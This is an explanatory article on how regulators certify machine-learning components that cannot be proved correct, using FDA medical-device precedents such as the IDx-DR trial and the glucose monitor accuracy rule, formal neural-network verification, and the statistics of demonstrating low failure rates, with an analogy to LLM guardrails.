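# Certifying components that cannot be proved correct: precedents from machine learning in medical devices

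## What does it mean that a component cannot be proved correct?

Certification is the process by which a regulator decides that a product is safe enough to sell or operate. For safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill, engineers traditionally support that decision by specifying what each part must do and providing evidence that it does so. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Engineers usually can't provide the same support for these models, because nobody has a full specification for most of the jobs people give them.

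Regulators have still authorised such models for medical use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. Its list had grown to about 1,450 devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA relied on measured performance, limits on use and surveillance after sale, rather than requiring makers to prove their models correct. People who build safety filters for chatbots now face much the same problem as those makers.

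### A specification, and the lack of one

Suppose a dose calculator's specification is to multiply a patient's weight by 15 milligrams per kilogram and cap the result at 1,000 milligrams. A programmer can prove that the code follows this specification or test every possible input. If the scale reads from 1.0 to 200.0 kilograms in steps of 0.1, there are 1,991 inputs, and a laptop can test them all in well under a second. Either method is deterministic verification, which means showing, by proof or complete test against a specification, that a component always does what the specification requires. Pharmacologists may still find that 15 milligrams per kilogram is wrong for a newborn, but that would be a fault in the specification rather than the code.

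A program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays cannot be tested on every possible input, because the number of possible images of 512 by 512 pixels in 256 shades of grey has more than 630,000 digits. A deeper problem is that nobody can write the program's specification. Radiologists can say whether a given image shows pneumonia (and sometimes disagree), but none of them can state a rule that sorts every possible array of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that defining mathematically whether a picture shows a dog or a cat is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a neural network. More diligent engineers would not supply the missing specification, because its absence is the reason for using machine learning.

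The developer can offer statistical assurance, which is evidence from a sample that a failure rate is below a stated level, with a stated confidence.

### Deterministic, locked, provable

People often confuse three properties when they argue about AI in safety-critical products. A component is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A model is locked if its parameters stay fixed until the maker releases a new version, and adaptive if they change in use. A component is provable if someone can state what it must do and show that it does so for every input the statement covers.

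A locked X-ray classifier is normally deterministic, so it gives the same scan the same score every time. This means an investigator can reproduce an error, and last month's test results still describe the software now running. But the score can still be wrong, and a deterministic classifier that misses a tumour in a scan will miss it every time it processes that scan.

A component can also be locked without being deterministic. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of writing to generate text piece by piece, usually picks each piece partly at random, so a locked LLM can give two different answers to the same question. Turning off the random choice makes the LLM close to deterministic but no more provable. A booking program that picks at random among free appointments is not deterministic, yet a programmer can prove that it never books the same slot twice.

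Even a network described as deterministic can give slightly different outputs on different machines, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers had to keep the software version and platform constant to get repeatable verdicts on borderline cases.

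### What formal verification does establish

That competition exists because researchers can prove some things about neural networks, the family of models behind most current AI. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic, and taken as a whole it is a function *f* from one list of numbers to another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the verification problem in one line. Given a set *X* of inputs and a property *ψ* of outputs, decide whether

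∀ *x* ∈ *X*: *ψ*(*f*(*x*))

A verifier checks whether the property holds for every input in the set, whereas a test checks a single input. The verifier looks for a counterexample and either finds one, proves that none can exist, or stops without an answer.

The property researchers usually try to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the correct label to an image *x*₀ and the same label to every image within a small distance *ε* of it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that research has concentrated heavily on this property. Researchers favour it because it avoids the need for the missing specification. A person supplies the right label for one image, and the proof shows that the network gives that label to all images close to it. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, each colour value may shift by up to 1/255 of its range. The next patient's scan will almost never be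 that close to a labelled one, and the proof does not cover scans that are further away.

Most verifiers push bounds through the network, and a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how those bounds can become too loose. Let two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which each lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results. A verifier that tracks only the intervals bounds the answer between −4 and 4, but *x*₂ cancels, so the answer is 2*x*₁ and lies between −2 and 2. The interval bound is safe but twice as wide as necessary, and the excess compounds with every layer. Better methods account for the cancellation by expressing each bound in terms of the original inputs. When even those bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region into pieces and tries each one separately, and the number of pieces can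 grow exponentially. For networks built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero), the problem is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that output turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one per advisory. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write real requirements for the networks, such as "if the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, advise a turn to the right". Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties in 2017. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes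 each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The table gives the results of the overall winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on four of the competition's benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
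| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The tool proved every query about a network of 138 million parameters but left more than a third unresolved on networks about two thousand times smaller. The smaller networks are transformers, the design that underlies LLMs, which contains more kinds of arithmetic that are hard to bound. The benchmark's designers had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries proved. That result deserves some caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the designers had removed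 nearly all cases with counterexamples, so this benchmark cannot expose a tool that wrongly reports queries as proved.

Much less can be proved about language models. Verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked on one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes proofs about the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. With input changes limited to 0.001, the method certified just under half of the queries of one type.

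Even successful proofs have two weaknesses. First, many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on rounded numbers. Researchers have tried to verify the actual code, including the rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved fell below 10% when the task involved whole networks. Second, the verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect.

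A verifier can usefully rule out a particular kind of misbehaviour in a particular region of inputs, but it cannot show that an X-ray classifier recognises pneumonia, because nobody can specify that property in a form the verifier can check.

### Measured performance

The alternative is to count errors. Suppose a developer runs the X-ray classifier on 500 images that experts have already labelled, 100 with pneumonia and 400 without. It flags 90 of the 100 with pneumonia, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. It leaves 380 of the 400 without pneumonia unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 95%. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an image is flagged. A lower threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the classifier catches more disease and raises more false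 alarms.

The device detected 90 of the 100 cases in the sample, but its true sensitivity could be lower than 90%. A one-sided confidence bound estimates how much lower. Here the 95% lower bound is about 84%, which means that if the true sensitivity were any lower than that, a sample of 100 cases would show 90 or more hits less than 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the regulator is concerned only that the device might be worse than its test result. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the measured figure. With 900 hits in 1,000 cases, it rises to about 88%.

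Unlike a proof, a 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. It also describes only an average over patients like those in the sample, so it doesn't guarantee a correct result for any one image, and it no longer applies if the hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the test. But the bound is about whether the classifier finds pneumonia, which matters more to people than the local robustness that a proof can establish.

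### Guardrails

A guardrail is a component that checks an LLM's inputs or outputs and blocks, alters or redirects those that break a policy. A company might use one guardrail to stop requests to its chatbot for help making a weapon, and another to catch answers that contain dangerous medical advice.

Some guardrails can be proved correct. A filter that blocks every message containing a run of 16 digits, as a crude protection for card numbers, has an exact specification, and a programmer can verify it as thoroughly as the dose calculator. The most important policies rarely have such a specification. "Helps someone to make a weapon" has no definition that covers all possible strings of text, just as "shows pneumonia" has none that covers all possible arrays of pixels, so developers commonly train a model to recognise violations. The terms used for diagnostic tests then apply directly to the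 guardrail. Sensitivity is the share of violating messages that it catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable messages that it lets through.

The text filter in the table comes closest to being a formally verified trained guardrail, and its designers, Marco Casadio and colleagues, suggest that verified models could screen the inputs of larger systems. The filter has two small networks, one for recognizing when a user is asking if the chatbot is human and one for classifying medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers then generated misspellings and paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and used a verification tool to check whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The tool proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

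The result is real, but it covers only a very small object. The proof starts from the 30 numbers and leaves out the language model that produced them. A paraphrase the designers never generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type.

### The legal standard for medical devices

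The FDA judges devices by a rule dating from 1978, section 860.7 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). It requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. A device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh any probable risks, provided that people use it as intended and with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective when it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population". Both definitions depend on the intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users, patients and setting for which the FDA authorises the device.

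The assurance must rest on valid scientific evidence. The rule puts well-controlled investigations first, but also accepts partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market. It excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. The evidence is sufficient if qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the assurance exists.

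The legal standard of reasonable assurance has never required a manufacturer to prove that a device always works. It could not, because it also covers pacemakers and artificial hips, and nobody can prove that a hip will hold in every body. The standard is therefore not a concession that the FDA made to machine learning. A classifier that misses one in ten cases of pneumonia can meet it if the benefits outweigh the misses.

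The FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices. Class I covers low-risk devices, class II moderate-risk ones and class III high-risk ones. All three are subject to general controls, such as registration and adverse event reporting. Class II devices can also be subject to special controls, which are requirements the FDA sets for every device of one type, sometimes with numerical thresholds. A device belongs in class III when these controls would not give enough assurance and the device sustains life, is very important for preventing impairment of health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

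There are three main routes to market:

- 510(k): the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.
- De Novo: for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. A maker who proposes class II must also draft the special controls for it.
- Premarket approval (PMA): for high-risk devices, with clinical evidence to support the approval.

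The Congressional Research Service notes that most AI-enabled devices are in class II and went through the 510(k) route. Their review mainly compared them with an earlier product, which is very different from checking them against a specification.

Two international standards cover how the manufacturer works. IEC 62304 sets out processes for developing and maintaining medical software, and requires more rigour where a failure could do more harm. ISO 14971 sets out how to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor them after sale.

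Locked models fit this system more easily than adaptive ones. Section 860.7 requires the test device in a well-controlled investigation to be standardised in design and performance, which is hard to achieve with a model that changes during the study. The FDA also evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a maker who later changes a model generally has to file again unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for that change.

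## What evidence does the FDA accept before a machine-learning device is sold?

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, after a trial with 900 patients. Four years later it cleared a revised version after the maker reran the software on images from the same trial. Like the revised version, most AI devices reach the market by comparison with an earlier device.

### The IDx-DR trial

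In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI, one whose results need no clinician to review the images, that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The program checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from which more than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision each year. Doctors can treat the disease best when they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR allows the check to be done in a primary care clinic. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and within seconds the program returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, more than mild retinopathy not detected, or images too poor to judge.

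*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind that decision. IDx, the maker, paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design and statistics. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never imaged an eye before and received four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the study began and blocked IDx's access to it until the data were final.

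To test whether the program was right, the investigators compared its results with a more reliable diagnosis. After the IDx-DR check, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the pictures by majority vote, without seeing the program's result.

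The protocol fixed the acceptance criteria, the performance thresholds for the test, before anyone ran it. Each measure had a floor *p*₀, and the statistical test set two hypotheses about the true rate *p* against each other:

*H*₀: *p* < *p*₀  against  *H*ₐ: *p* ≥ *p*₀

The minimum was 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial succeeded only if the researchers could reject, for both measures, the null hypothesis (*H*₀) that the true value was no higher than the minimum. Each test allowed at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis wrongly. The protocol also set higher goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

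| Measure | Patients | Estimate | 95% interval | Floor | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Gave a usable result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – | – |

The estimates for sensitivity and specificity differ slightly from the raw fractions because they come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrects for the way the trial recruited some of its patients. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints. Both estimates are above their goals, as is the whole interval for specificity, but the interval for sensitivity reaches down to 81.8%. That interval is wide because only 198 patients had the disease. The trial therefore gives good grounds for believing that the program catches more than 75% of cases, and weaker grounds for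 believing that it catches more than 85%.

Most of the 25 cases the program missed were milder ones. Using the photographs alone, readers judged that 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the program flagged 37 of them. When the readers also used cross-sectional scans, which reveal swelling that may not be visible in photographs, they identified 51 such patients, of whom the program had flagged 47.

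The sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. The program gave no result for 33 patients whom the reading centre had graded, and ten of those had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. The FDA accepted this because the labelling includes instructions for clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. Another 40 patients had no grade from the reading centre. Assuming the program was wrong about all of them, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 80.7%, below the goal but above the floor.

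A clinic will also care about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. In the trial it was 73% (173 of 238). This value depends on how common the disease is, which the investigators deliberately raised partway through by seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. Among the 500 patients who joined without this selection, 19% had the disease, against 24% overall. At 19%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 69%.

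An almost identical version of the program had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop and suggest reasons for it. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same flat photographs that the program analysed, so neither could detect swelling that shows only in stereo. In the trial, novices took the photographs for the program, whereas experienced photographers took those for the reference standard. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which reduced the bias that arises when researchers choose their cases. A regulator that had relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss about 3 in every 100 cases, but in the clinics it missed about 13.

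Even so, a sensitivity of 87% compares well with that of ophthalmologists. Earlier studies measured them against the same grading scale and found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, though in different patients.

### How the FDA weighed it

A smaller study tested whether the result depends on who operates the camera. Three operators using two cameras performed the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 patients. For 23 patients, the program gave the same answer every time it gave one, and for the other, it did so nine times out of ten. *IDx-DR*, a page by the medical-software firm Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's decision summary, including this study and the agency's reasoning about risk.

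The FDA treated missed cases as the main danger, but reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening gives another chance to find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker, since the device exists because so many patients do not go. The FDA was less concerned about false alarms, because they send patients to an examination that doctors already recommend once a year.

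The FDA authorised the program only for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. It carries warnings that it does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease.

It also created a new type of device, "retinal diagnostic software", with special controls that bind every later maker. They are in section 886.1100 of title 21, which appears in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations). A maker must provide:

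- clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, with sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, and a confidence interval for each
- data on how much the results vary with the user and the camera
- a training programme, and a test of its effect on users
- a protocol defining how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- labelling that gives the clinical results and describes the patients and clinics in the study.

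The regulation sets no minimum for any of these measures. The 85% goal applied to one trial, and a later manufacturer could argue for a lower one. The regulation also describes the device as containing "an adaptive algorithm", although the system in the trial was locked.

### Confidence bounds written into law

Two weeks before it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA classified another new type of device, the integrated continuous glucose monitor, and wrote numerical acceptance criteria into the rule itself. The monitor is a sensor, worn on the body, that estimates blood glucose every few minutes and can send its readings to an automated insulin pump. The rule, section 862.1355, applies whether or not the sensor uses machine learning. It shows how a regulator can write a statistical acceptance criterion into law for a component that sends data to a safety-critical system.

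The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022), the order that codified the rule, requires the maker to compare sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements taken in parallel. The maker then calculates the share of readings that fall within a given distance of the laboratory value. For readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), for example, "the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound must exceed 85 percent". The full set for adults is:

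| Sensor reading | Permitted distance from blood value | Lower bound on the share within it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | 85% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | ±15% | 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 80% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% |
| Whole range | ±20% | 87% |

Some errors are serious enough to have their own limits. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no matching blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute while it is falling by more than 2, or the reverse.

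The rule applies to the lower bound, which depends on the size of the study as well as the device's accuracy. According to Innolitics, 88.5% of low readings from the Dexcom G6, the first device of the type, fell within 15 mg/dL, and the lower bound was 85.4%. A much smaller study with the same 88.5% would have failed because its lower bound would have been further below that figure.

The requirement is stricter at low glucose because errors there can quickly cause harm. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so a patient or pump that acts on a falsely high reading can deliver too much and lower glucose further. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (2016) describes this risk for automated dosing. The FDA noted in its review of the G6 that severe low glucose can cause loss of consciousness, seizures and, rarely, death. The order lists inappropriate treatment after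 a false reading among the risks, but does not explain the individual numbers.

The requirements are only partly stricter at the low end, however. Below 70 mg/dL, 85% of readings must fall in the narrow band, compared with 70% in the middle range. But the band there is a fixed 15 mg/dL rather than 15%, since 15% of 50 mg/dL would be only 7.5 mg/dL. At a true value of 50 mg/dL, this allows an error of 30%. The wide band must contain 98% of readings below 70 mg/dL, slightly less than the 99% required in the middle range.

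The rule also sorts readings by the sensor's value rather than the patient's true glucose. If the true value is 50 and the sensor shows 90, the reading counts in the middle range, where the requirements for low readings do not apply. The ±40% requirement covers this dangerous kind of error, because 40% of 50 is 20 and the sensor is off by 40. The maker must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of middle-range readings are off by more than 40%. A sensor that reports every five minutes makes 288 readings a day, so even an error rate just under 1% could mean two or three such readings daily.

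Errors in readings from one person also tend to be correlated, so a thousand readings from ten people are much weaker evidence than a thousand readings from a thousand people. A calculation that ignores this makes the bound look better than it is. The retinal software rule requires makers to justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent, but the glucose rule has no such requirement.

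Makers have a strong reason to meet the FDA's accuracy standard, because a glucose sensor that meets it belongs in class II and can use the 510(k) route, while one that does not falls into class III by default. *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy* (Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard the strictest of any regulator and lists six devices that had met it, all from Abbott or Dexcom.

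The thresholds may not mark the point at which a sensor becomes safe. By Innolitics's figures, the G6 exceeded the seven bounds in the table by only 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that the FDA set the thresholds near what the first device could achieve. That is a reasonable way to stop later devices from being worse, but it does not show how much accuracy an insulin pump needs.

### Equivalence from device to device

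Both rules began with a De Novo request, which is the exception. Once the FDA classifies a new type of device this way, the maker of a later device can use it as a predicate, the earlier product to which the maker claims substantial equivalence in a 510(k). The later device can then become a predicate itself.

The FDA can accept evidence from an earlier version's trial when it clears an updated device, as it did with IDx-DR. According to Innolitics, the submission for an updated version cleared in 2021 contained no new clinical performance data and referred to the original trial. In June 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3, with the 2021 device as the predicate. Version 2.3 had a new image quality classifier, which decides whether the photographs are good enough to analyse. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes the clinical evidence as a retrospective study of 850 participants from the 2017 trial.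 Sensitivity was 87.7%, against 87.4% for the older version, and specificity was 90.1% against 89.5%. The share of patients who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. The intervals Innolitics gives for the two versions overlap almost entirely for sensitivity, largely for specificity, and only partly for the share of patients who got a result.

Rerunning software on stored images is inexpensive and lets a maker compare the old and new versions on the same patients. But it can't fully reproduce what happened in the clinic. In the trial, staff retook photographs when the quality classifier rejected them, so the stored images partly reflect the old classifier's choices. A new classifier would have rejected different photographs, and there is no way to know what the replacements would have looked like. A test set becomes less informative each time a maker uses it, because developers who know the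 earlier results can tune later versions to them, even unintentionally.

Larger changes have led to new trials. When the maker of IDx-DR moved to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, it enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A competitor, AEYE Health, obtained a 510(k) clearance for its retinal program in November 2022, under the regulation that IDx-DR had created, according to Innolitics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of that program with more than 1,200 patients. The evidence behind a 510(k) is not always thin, because a new maker must supply clinical data where the special controls require it, as they do for retinal software.

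Small losses can add up over a chain of comparisons. If the FDA accepted any device whose sensitivity was no more than two points below its predicate's, five clearances could lower sensitivity from 87% to 77%. The retinal figures show no such decline, but only a fixed threshold, like the one in the glucose rule, rules it out. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 relied on a bridging study and on data combined with its predicate's, according to Innolitics, but it still had to meet the same numerical bounds as the G6.

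*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. All were in class II; 159 used the 510(k) route and nine used De Novo. The public summaries identify a main predicate for 155 of the 510(k) devices. Some devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 different predicates. The predicates' median time on the market was 2.2 years.

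Only four of the 141 predicates had come through De Novo. The FDA had cleared the other 137 by comparison with earlier devices, so finding the original evidence means going back at least one more step, and often several. Fifty of the predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. A maker can claim that a machine-learning program is equivalent to conventional software if the two have the same intended use and the new technology raises no different questions of safety. The older product's record may then contain little evidence of how a trained model fails, for instance on patients unlike those in its training data.

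The less demanding 510(k) route is also faster. In 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request.

### Gaps in the published evidence

In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2022 and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or about 43%. The count is now out of date because the FDA's list has nearly tripled since.

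Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's decision summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 49 (29%) included both sensitivity and specificity, 73 (43%) gave the sex of the patients in the test data, and 26 (15.5%) gave their race or ethnicity. Race or ethnicity had been given for only 3.6% of the 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The paper's abstract describes the 15.5% as the share with "demographic data", which overstates how much was missing, because 77 summaries (46%) gave at least one of sex and race or ethnicity.

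These figures cover only what has been published. The FDA's reviewers see a full submission, most of which stays confidential, so a maker may have recorded the patients' race even if the summary omits it. Some devices also have no sensitivity to report, such as AI products that sharpen an image or measure the volume of an organ, and a different measure is appropriate for them.

The omissions still matter, because a model can perform well on average and badly for one group. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of AI in cardiology, nine of which found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. The widest gap they mention was in sensitivity, which was 52.6% in one group and 39.6% in the other. The IDx-DR trial published its patients' race and ethnicity and found that neither had a significant effect on sensitivity. With 198 cases, it could have detected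 a large difference but might well have missed a moderate one.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

Critics conclude from these gaps that the FDA clears too many AI devices without clinical validation. The usual reply is that the law is meant to require more evidence for riskier devices. A program that outlines a kidney for a radiologist to check does not need the trial that an autonomous diagnostic program needs, and demanding one would delay useful tools. When the FDA proposed to move some radiology detection software from premarket approval to the 510(k) route, it argued that the change would reduce the burden on industry and give patients more timely access, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

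IDx-DR is in class II, like all 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024, yet it had a prospective trial because no clinician would check its answers. Where a clinician does make the decision, the FDA can ask how well the clinician and program perform together, rather than how well the program performs alone. According to the eCFR, the special controls for radiology software that characterises suspicious lesions require the maker to specify in advance how it will test whether the device improves readers' performance. That is the right test for such a tool, since a radiologist may start to rely on the software and look less carefully.

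Defending limited evidence as proportionate to a device's risk assumes that the human check works, which a test on stored images without any readers cannot establish. The same reasoning could also be used to remove premarket review altogether. The Congressional Research Service notes that an exemption from premarket notification had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device, which would let makers sell them without a 510(k) review. Low risk can justify a smaller study, but it is a poor reason for leaving a description of the patients out of the public summary. A hospital needs to know whom the maker tested a device on to judge whether the results apply to its own patients, and for 142 of the 168 devices the summary gave neither race nor ethnicity.

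## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

The FDA authorised IDx-DR although it misses about 13 in every 100 cases of disease. A flight computer has to fail far less often, and the lower the permitted failure rate, the more trials a tester needs to show that a component meets it.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a component fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester runs it on *n* independent inputs typical of those it will meet in use. It handles each one correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is very small and the component passes anyway, the true failure rate is probably lower than *p*. A run without failures excludes the rate *p*, at confidence 1 − *δ*, when

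(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*, which means *n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05, and its natural logarithm is about −3. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* trials. If *n* trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

- To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 trials.
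- To exclude 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956.
- To exclude one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from radiology. An established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known rate. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is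 at least as safe.

### When something does

If the tester sees *k* failures in *n* trials, the exact binomial upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability *δ*:

∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *δ*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. With no failures, only the first term remains and the equation reduces to the earlier formula. For the pneumonia classifier, which missed 10 of 100 cases, it gives the 84% lower bound on sensitivity.

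Failures make a claim more expensive without ruling it out. These are the approximate numbers of trials needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence:

| Failures seen | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740 has two chances to pass. A component with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that procedure about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

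### The argument of 1993

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on each aircraft. In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined ways a tester might try to avoid the long testing needed to demonstrate such a low failure rate, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

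Testing many copies of a system at once does not save enough time to establish very low failure rates. For example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed.

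Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams' versions tend to fail on the same ones. A feasible test may not reveal these shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

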